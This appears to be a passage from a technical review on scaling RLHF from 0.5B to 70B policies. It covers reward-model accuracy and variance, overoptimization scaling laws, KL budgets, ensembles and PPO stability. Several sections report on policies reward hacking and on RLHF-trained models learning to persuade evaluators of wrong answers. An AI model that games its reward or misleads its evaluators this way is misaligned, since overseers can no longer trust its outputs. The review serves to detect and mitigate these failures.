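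Razin and colleagues started from an SFT version of Pythia-2.8B and used a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed only in how many of the training prompts came with pairs of responses from the policy itself rather than from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

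| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Of the five trained reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's responses has the highest accuracy on a standard held-out set (76.2%), so a team selecting by that measure would choose it. But its accuracy is only 58.7% on the responses it would have to judge during policy training, and it has the lowest variance of the five. Reward models of this kind trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model.

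The squeezed gold reward raised the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models even worked better than the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but this is weak evidence about ordinary reward models because the comparison included the squeezed gold reward, which was perfectly accurate but deliberately weakened.

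Accuracy still matters in longer runs. Policies trained with an inaccurate reward model stopped improving sooner, and some got worse. Policies trained with an accurate one also stayed closer to the reference model for the same gold reward.

A further experiment trained several Pythia and Llama policies of up to 3B parameters with four public reward models. The best reward model differed from one policy to another. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, gave the scores with the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the gold reward. A steep reward curve in a 0.5B run may mean only that the reward model spreads its scores widely.

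All of these experiments trained on learned rewards using RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt, and in some cases GRPO. The exact correlations may not carry over to PPO, which has a critic and clipping. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which amplifies a weak signal and its noise equally. But the difference between accuracy on the policy's responses and accuracy on other models' responses doesn't depend on the algorithm, so it would matter for PPO too.

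### What benchmark scores predict about PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the link to PPO directly. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that ranks the good response above each bad one 90% of the time picks the right answer only 73% of the time if its errors are independent.

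The first experiment used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed model writes several responses and the reward model chooses one. With 16 responses per prompt from an 8B SFT model, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The second experiment trained the same 8B model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and the better PPO runs reached about 60, close to a model trained with DPO on the same preferences.

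Razin and colleagues' theory explains part of this difference. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. PPO also uses the gaps between scores.

The other part of the explanation is a mismatch between reward model and policy. The policy in these PPO runs was Tulu 3 8B SFT, and reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve it despite having some of the highest benchmark scores. Both models come from the same pretrained Llama, so a shared base model was not enough. Results also fell when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own SFT model instead of downloading that reward model. For a team moving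 from 0.5B to 70B, this means training a new reward model from the 70B SFT model or a close relative, and repeating the tests on it.

Scores may be even less useful for choosing among the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results for top models. Correlations are unstable when scores span a narrow range, so this result is a reason to ignore small differences rather than to prefer lower scores.

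The evidence that a reward model can be too accurate is weaker. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on three T5 models of about 60 million to 770 million parameters, a range that includes 0.5B. The models wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions, and separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that policies overfit to the most accurate reward models.

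But other reward models judged the results, and they were hardly more accurate than the best ones used for training.

| Quality | Accuracy of the training reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

A judge that is wrong in nearly a third of cases may rate one policy above another because of its own mistakes. The experiment also varied accuracy by stopping reward-model training at different points, which changes the spread of the scores. On relevance and completeness, the best reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, as Razin and colleagues would predict, but on factuality the best model's rewards varied less. These results are a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone, but they don't justify preferring a less accurate one.

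### What improves as the reward model grows

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, with users' votes as the preferences. They used the same learning rate and batch size for every model and measured the pairwise loss on other test sets during training.

The effect of more training depended on what the test measured. At all three sizes, it made the models better at spotting inserted factual errors and well-written answers that missed the question. The 72B model also improved on every test with a correct answer, which covered mathematics, programming, science and following exact instructions. The 7B model improved a little on two of these tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5B model improved on none. On tests of people's general preferences, more training helped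 none of the models, and the 7B and 72B models performed about equally until the researchers adjusted for style. A rising loss can come from overconfidence as well as from more mistakes, so some of the smaller models' decline may be a calibration problem.

Part of the difference is that small models rely more on style. In the StackExchange data, people tended to prefer longer answers, and every model exaggerated this preference, though larger models and those trained for longer did so less. Early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer but only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. If people chose the longer answer in 70% of a test set's pairs, a reward model with those accuracies scores about 75% overall. A team that sees only the overall score won't know that the model is close to guessing on pairs where people preferred the shorter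 answer.

A larger reward model also needs enough data to benefit from its size. When Wang and colleagues trained ordinary Qwen2.5 models on about 7,000 human preferences, moving from 7B to 72B raised accuracy on one set of mathematical comparisons by 2 points, from 70.7% to 72.8%. With about 800,000 preferences, the same move added 11 points, from 76.6% to 87.8%. Comparing model sizes on a small preference set can therefore understate the benefit of a larger reward model.

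*RewardBench 2* contains a direct test of margins, in a part called Ties. Its questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues trained 8B and 70B reward models on the same combined data:

| Starting model | Average over six parts, 8B | Average, 70B | Ties, 8B | Ties, 70B |
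|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | 68.2 | 72.2 | 60.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.8 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 |

Size improved the margins far more than it improved the average. Other factors can improve them too, since a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with the same data scored 87.6 on Ties. It also beat both 70B reward models at mathematics.

*Nemotron-Cascade* tests how differences in reward-model accuracy affect a policy. It trains reward models from Qwen2.5 Instruct models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B on the same 82,000 preference pairs, then uses each one to train the same 7B policy with GRPO. The reward models score 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on RewardBench. Although these scores span only 3.2 points, the 72B model makes about 40% fewer errors than the 7B one.

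The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored best on Arena-Hard, a chat test judged by a language model, after the team adjusted the scores for length and formatting. This adjustment greatly changed the score of the policy trained with the 7B reward model, because that policy had raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. The policy trained with the 72B model was also about 3 points more accurate on a competition mathematics test, although the training prompts contained no mathematics. Programming scores differed by less than a point.

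The smaller reward model also made training less stable. In early runs with it, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350, even with a small KL penalty. Two changes moved the best checkpoint to step 950: averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses, and squashing each group's rewards to between −1 and 1. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without these changes or a KL penalty.

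| Method with the 7B reward model | Best step | Arena-Hard | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Plus averaging within responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Plus squashed rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Squashing the rewards kept the run going for 400 more steps and raised the ordinary score by 2 points, but the adjusted score fell slightly. The extra training may have improved style more than substance. A team that fixes an unstable 0.5B run this way could be working around an inaccurate reward model, and its 70B run might not need the fix.

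The Nemotron-Cascade experiment is the clearest evidence that reward-model size affects the policy, though it used GRPO, tested a single policy size, and included no reward model below 7B. Hou and colleagues also found that a 32B reward model helped more than a 9B one on reasoning tasks.

### Can a 0.5B reward model judge a 70B policy?

A reward model can be much smaller than its policy. InstructGPT successfully trained a 175B policy with a 6B reward model, which is about 1/29 of the policy's size. But a 0.5B reward model is only 1/140 the size of a 70B policy.

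Small reward models have also improved. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, a 3B reward model from the Skywork series scored 74.7, only slightly below their own 70B reward model at 76.1, and an 8B Skywork model led the table with 84.1. The Skywork developers reported a score of about 61 for a 0.6B version, close to some of the 8B reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. Better data explains much of this progress. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* reports average gains of up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 from preference training on the beginnings and endings of web documents, without human labels.

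A score of 61 falls within the range where PPO results levelled off, but that finding came from an 8B policy and reward models of at least 7B. A 70B policy's responses are harder to tell apart than most benchmark pairs. Suppose it writes eight fluent solutions to an algebra problem, and two contain a sign error. A reward model that can't detect the error may score all eight on length or layout. Its reward variance would look healthy, and PPO would train the policy to write longer solutions.

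*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), the best-known study of weak supervision, gives little reason for confidence on this point. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. On ChatGPT's preference data, the strong models closed only about 10% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy they would have reached with correct labels. If the weak reward model were 65% accurate and the strong one could reach 75%, training on the weak one's labels would give about 66%. This shows that a strong model doesn't automatically correct a weak one's judgments. It doesn't show how much worse a policy trained against a weak reward model would be, because Burns and colleagues trained only reward models and did not run PPO with a weak one.

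Whether a 0.5B reward model can judge a 70B policy's responses probably depends on what separates the good ones from the bad. It may be able to recognize answers that are off topic, repetitive or badly formatted, since the abilities that improved at every size in *WorldPM* were of this kind. It is unlikely to reliably judge whether a 70B model's proof or program is correct, given that the 1.5B model failed to improve on every test of that sort. Both judgments are extrapolations, because no study described here trained a 70B policy with a 0.5B reward model. A larger reward model is the safer choice for a team with the money for a 70B policy, though the 0.5B one remains useful for testing the code.

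### What to measure again on the large policy

A team can test the reward model on the large policy before any PPO, because the test needs only responses from the 70B SFT model and fresh labels. With 500 pairs, one per prompt, an accuracy of 72% has a confidence interval of ±4 points, which is narrow enough to detect a drop like the one from 76% to 59% in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

| Measurement on the 70B model's responses | How to take it | Warning sign |
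|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Have people, or a judge they have checked, compare two responses to each prompt | Much lower than on the usual held-out pairs |
| Accuracy by length | Split the same pairs by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter | Close to 50% when the shorter response is better |
| Calibration | Compare predicted and actual preferences in groups of similar margin | Many mistakes among the largest margins |
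| Reward variance | Score 8 to 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, on a common scale | Much lower than for the 0.5B policy, or closely tied to length |

The 0.5B values are useful for comparison but shouldn't be used as pass marks. A 70B SFT model may write more consistent responses than a 0.5B one, which would lower the reward variance even with the same reward model. If accuracy is low on the large policy's responses, a natural remedy is to add labelled pairs of those responses to the reward model's training data. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, using such pairs for a quarter of the prompts, rather than none, raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 3 points and lowered it on other models' responses by less than 1 point.

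These measurements also go out of date during PPO, as the policy's responses diverge from the SFT model's. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that reward models overfit to features such as length and then become less accurate under this shift. They trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, and found that responses exploiting its errors lay far from the SFT model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. Tracking the share of such outliers during a run can help detect this exploitation. This check depends on their kind of reward model, so a team with an ordinary one has to collect new labels on responses from later checkpoints.

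## How the reward model's score and true quality separate as models grow

A reward model can score the SFT model's responses accurately but become unreliable during PPO, because training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can raise its score from such a model by apologizing more, without answering the question any better. Over-optimization begins when the gold reward starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

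Three other problems can look similar in the training logs:

| Problem | Reward model's score | Gold reward | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | Rises | Rises, then falls | A trusted judge prefers an earlier checkpoint to the latest one |
| PPO divergence | Usually drops or swings widely | Drops | KL divergence and importance ratios jump at the same time |
| Inaccurate reward model | Rises | Barely rises, or falls from the start | Accuracy on the SFT model's responses is already poor before PPO |
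| Length bias | Rises with length | Depends on whether the extra text helps | The improvement disappears among responses of similar length |

These problems can also occur together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes how a length bias can cause over-optimization, when the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. The two 1B summarization runs in which the policy stopped putting spaces between words were also over-optimized, since their total reward had gone up, whereas it normally drops when PPO diverges.

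### The gold-reward experiment

Tracking true quality through a whole PPO run would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who wrote *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6B reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of people. Its score was the gold reward by definition. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold reward counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept a tenth for testing.
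2. The team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling.
4. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model, and plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12M proxy chose from 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. When it chose from 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The pattern is erratic on single prompts and much smoother across many.

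Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence and $G(d)$ the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

$$G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b'd)$$

In each formula, the first coefficient sets how much the policy gains at first, and the second sets how quickly the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, so no theory guarantees them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

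### Where the peak falls

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\frac{dG}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1$$

The KL divergence at the peak is $(d^*)^2$, and the gain there is $b\,d^*$. Two made-up reward models with $a = 1$ show how much depends on $b$:

| $b$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost |
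|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |
| 0.5 | 7 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |

Raising $b$ by a quarter makes the peak come almost two-thirds earlier. A KL budget (the largest divergence a team allows before it stops training) may therefore suit one reward model but be far too large for another.

By the same formula, a policy that stops at $c$ times the best distance keeps a fraction $c(1 - \log c)$ of the best possible gain. A 20-nat budget keeps 82% of the gain when the peak is at 7 nats, and a 7-nat budget keeps 91% when the peak is at 20. At four times the best KL divergence the policy keeps 61%, and at a quarter of it 85%. Because stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late, a team that is unsure where the peak is should choose the smaller budget.

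Adding a KL penalty did not raise the peak gold reward in these experiments. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses could do more. Suppose a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

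$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

With $b = 0.5$ and a total KL divergence of 7.4 nats, two rounds gain 0.94 more than one round, and four rounds gain 1.88 more. The third and fourth rounds together add only as much as the second. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that the gains from retraining diminish and credits the finding to Gao and colleagues. However, Gao and colleagues derived it from their formula and left runs with several rounds to future work. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes another way to keep the reward model current, by giving it access to the policy's internal states so that its scores adapt during training.

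### Larger reward models, more data and ensembles

When Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B and made the reward model larger, $a$ hardly changed under PPO and $b$ fell smoothly, so the peak moved further out and became higher. Consistent with this, *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that training collapsed early with a 7B reward model but not with a 72B one.

A larger reward model can help even when it is bigger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using judges that read two stories and write down which is better. The policies learned through online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs of the policy's own responses, and a 32B judge supplied the gold ratings. For a 4B policy, the best judge was a 14B one that gave its verdict without reasoning first. Size wasn't the only factor,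 since among judges that did reason first, the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one.

The amount of preference data matters too. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped a great deal. A team that trains its 0.5B test pipeline on a small sample of its preference data may therefore see over-optimization earlier than it would with the full dataset.

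Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the KL budget should depend on the data. They treat the quality of responses as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Choosing the best of $N$ random responses improves quality by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ and costs roughly $\log N$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats can buy at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set a second limit, because $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest. Together these give

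$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, a larger budget brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization.

The experiments tested this with a 70B gold model, reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ at all three sizes. For the 0.6B reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain there, but both grow very slowly. By this rule, 500 times as much data justifies only about 6 more nats of KL divergence. This figure applies to best-of-n sampling and a similar reweighting of responses, since the experiments did not train a policy. PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget in nats can't carry over between them.

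A cheaper option than a larger reward model is an ensemble, which combines several reward models of the same size. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. In this invented example, one of the five overrates an answer full of apologies:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
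|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Direct | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The apologetic answer ranks higher under the mean because of one faulty score. The direct answer ranks higher under the other two rules because they penalize disagreement or ignore high outliers.

Coste and colleagues ran PPO on a 1.4B policy with a 7B gold model, and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. With a small KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were about as large as the policy, so a team can combine ensembles with larger reward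 models.

This experiment did not test a large policy, and ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share. All five reward models started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same preference data. If the data make all five overrate apologies, their scores will agree and none of the three rules will help.

### Do larger policies exploit a reward more?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner than a smaller one, although they had expected it might, since it is better at finding high-scoring responses. They trained 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12M proxy reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3B proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold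 scores.

Those are only two sizes, and the larger is five times the smaller, while 70B is 140 times 0.5B. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

The best-known evidence that more capable models exploit flawed rewards more comes from outside language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement-learning environments with flawed reward functions. They made the agents more capable in several ways, including larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions and less noisy observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply.

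An abrupt change like this makes it risky to extrapolate from small runs, because good results at 0.5B, 1B and 3B could give no hint of a drop at 30B. However, the flaws in these environments' reward functions did not change, and the agents had no pretrained knowledge of language. The study shows that sudden shifts are possible, but not how likely they are in RLHF.

Raychev and colleagues found that the effect of policy size depended on the judge. When a 4B judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8B policy reached its best gold rating at around step 130 of 460 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end. A team that chose its training length from the 0.6B run would have trained the 8B policy for more than three times as many steps as it took to peak. When a 4B judge answered directly, larger policies reached higher ratings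 and showed no such early decline.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding about 1.2B and 6B policies. One study measured the peak in training steps and the other in KL divergence, and an 8B policy may increase KL divergence more per step. Raychev and colleagues also used online DPO, did not average over training seeds, and relied on a learned gold judge. When they used a different judge to compare some of the stories, the results were inconclusive.

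At larger sizes, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that model size had almost no effect on reward hacking. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and GPT-4o-mini checked which items each answer satisfied. Three stronger models later checked its decisions. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited items (those not credited at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier) that all three rejected. At all three sizes, it started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

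The quality of the checker mattered far more. When GPT-OSS-120B checked the rubrics for the 7B policy, 15% to 21% of new credits were wrong, and the rate did not rise during training. Each run used one seed, and the reward came from a language model applying a rubric rather than a reward model that outputs a score.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger policies exploited the reward less. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They used two simple rule-based rewards. The weaker one scored only the form of the answer and strongly encouraged refusals, while the better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A 235B model judged which responses were reward hacking.

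| Policy size | Reward hacking, form-only reward | Reward hacking, reward that checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Most of the decline in reward hacking came before 8B. With the form-only reward, going from 8B to 32B reduced it by less than a point, and 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were still worse than those of its SFT version. Changing the reward helped the 2B model about as much as scaling it to halfway between 4B and 8B would have.

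The choice of algorithm could even reverse the trend. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for anything else. With RLOO, the share of harmless questions that got a worse answer than before training rose from 79.5% at 2B to 86.1% at 8B. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 78.2% to 73.9%. A team that switches algorithms between its small and large runs can't assume size will have the same effect.

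### Frequency, severity and difficulty of detection

These studies disagree partly because "more exploitation" can mean that exploitation happens more often, does more damage, or is harder to notice.

| Study | Source of the reward | What it measured | As the policy grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Learned reward model | KL divergence at the peak gold reward | Hardly changes |
| Pan and colleagues | Flawed reward function | True reward | Often falls, sometimes abruptly |
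| Raychev and colleagues | Judge that reasons first | Training step at the peak gold rating | Comes earlier |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language model with a rubric | Share of new credits that are wrong | Rises equally during training |
| Yao and colleagues | Fixed rules | Share of responses that are reward hacking | Falls |

The frequency and severity of reward hacking can change independently. In the rubric study, wrong credits became more common at the same rate in all three policies, but the larger policies also earned more deserved credit and still gave better answers, as judged by the three stronger models. In the multimodal study, reward hacking was less than half as common at 32B as at 2B, but the average loss of quality compared with the SFT model shrank only from 0.98 to 0.64 points on a ten-point scale.

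Detecting the gap between score and quality may be the problem that worsens most with size. A 0.5B policy that repeats itself for a high score is easy to catch by reading a few samples, but a 70B policy can write a fluent, well-organized answer that is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that, in question answering and programming, training on an imperfect reward led models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness improved, but human approval rose slightly or fell. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves unsure.

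People can therefore approve wrong answers or reject correct ones, so a quick human check is an unreliable measure of a capable policy's true quality. The study didn't compare model sizes, so the idea that a 70B policy would mislead people more than a 7B one is an inference from the larger model's greater fluency.

Automated judges also miss problems. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the medical answers of the 7B policy trained with the better rubric checker on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something. In the story-writing study, one highly rated 4B policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can easily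 miss this repetition, but a count of repeated openings finds it.

### Stopping at the right checkpoint

The reward model's score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In the rubric study, the 7B policy trained with the weak checker scored best at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, but the checker's score did not show the decline.

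A separate judge can show when to stop training, but running three strong models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs less compute in the policy's own probabilities. They sampled answers with the rubric in the prompt and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed as the policy improved and stopped narrowing at about the time real improvement ended. Stopping at the smallest gap lost at most 0.13% of the best reward from the three stronger models, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the checker's highest score.

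The signal worked at 7B, 14B and 32B, but the best stopping point differed. The three stronger models gave their highest scores at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy. Step 400 was the last checkpoint of the 32B run, so that policy might have kept improving. The method also needs a written rubric, so a team whose reward model outputs only a score still needs a separate judge.

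### Can a KL budget chosen at 0.5B be reused?

A KL budget chosen at 0.5B is a reasonable starting point at 70B, but not a safe limit. The evidence for reusing it is strongest when only the policy changes and the reward model, its data and the algorithm stay the same. Even then, the direct evidence covers only 1.2B and 6B policies, and the reward model may be less accurate on responses from a much larger policy.

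Most teams will also train a larger reward model for the larger policy. By the formula, this moves the peak further out, so the old budget would probably be too small, which is less harmful than one that is too large. If the 70B policy exploits the reward model sooner, though, the old budget could be too large. The KL coefficient $\beta$ can't replace a budget, because the divergence it allows also depends on the reward scale and the length of training.

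The effect of a KL budget also depends on response length. The KL divergence of a response is the sum over its tokens, so 10 nats is 0.2 nats per token over 50 tokens but 0.02 over 500. If the larger policy writes longer answers, the same total budget holds each token closer to the reference model on average. Logging both total and average per-token KL makes the two runs easier to compare.

A team can estimate the peak during the large run itself, but two early checkpoints aren't enough to set a KL budget. Dividing the gold gain by $d$ makes the formula linear in $\log d$, $G/d = a - b\log d$, so two checkpoints determine $a$ and $b$. If the gain is 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.31 at 4 nats, then $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, and the predicted peak is at about 7 nats. Measuring 1.41 instead of 1.31 at the second checkpoint would move the predicted peak to about 15 nats, so an error of 0.1 would double the budget.

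It is safer to save checkpoints at regular distances, for example 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats, and have a judge that played no part in training compare their responses to the same held-out prompts. The team can then keep the best checkpoint once later ones are clearly worse. A 0.5B run is a good place to test this procedure, including whether the judge detects a deliberately over-optimized policy.

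## PPO stability and which settings carry over

A KL budget helps only if the run stays stable long enough to use it, and PPO can collapse within a few updates. A setting that prevents collapse at 0.5B may be unnecessary or too weak at 70B.

### Signals of a stable run

A PPO setup is stable if its training signals stay finite and within limits the team chose beforehand, for the full planned length and across several random seeds. Several seeds are needed because whether a run collapses depends partly on chance. If one run in ten collapses, three runs will still all finish without collapsing 73% of the time.

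| Signal | Definition | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average reward-model score, logged without the KL penalty | A sudden drop, or a few responses with extreme scores |
| KL divergence | Distance from the reference model, per response and per token | A jump between neighbouring batches |
| Clipped fraction | Share of tokens whose importance ratio lies outside 1 ± ε | Zero throughout, or a steady rise |
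| Critic error | Average squared gap between the critic's prediction and the return | A sharp rise |
| Entropy | The policy's average uncertainty about the next token | A fall towards zero, or a steady climb |
| Gradient size | Length of the gradient vector before any clipping | Spikes, or exactly zero |
| Response length | Average number of tokens | An abrupt change in either direction |

The critic's squared error depends on the reward's scale, since doubling every reward quadruples the error. A team can instead compare a 0.5B run with a 70B run using the explained variance, $1 - \mathrm{Var}(R-V)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$, where $R$ is the return and $V$ is the critic's prediction. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that always predicts the same number.

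The entropy after the text $s$ is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A policy that splits its probability equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39 nats, while one that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another has 0.06. When entropy collapses, the policy writes nearly the same response every time, so the scores vary too little for it to learn much. Possible causes include a learning rate that is too high and a reward that one stock phrase can satisfy. One remedy is a bonus for high entropy, but it is sensitive to its settings. When Zheng and colleagues tried it on a 7B model, changing one threshold by 10% made training fail.

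None of these signals measures improvement. A policy that never changes has a KL divergence of 0, importance ratios of exactly 1, no clipped tokens, and constant entropy and length, so its log looks more stable than that of any working run. A team therefore needs to check that the weights have changed, and then have a judge that wasn't used in training compare the responses.

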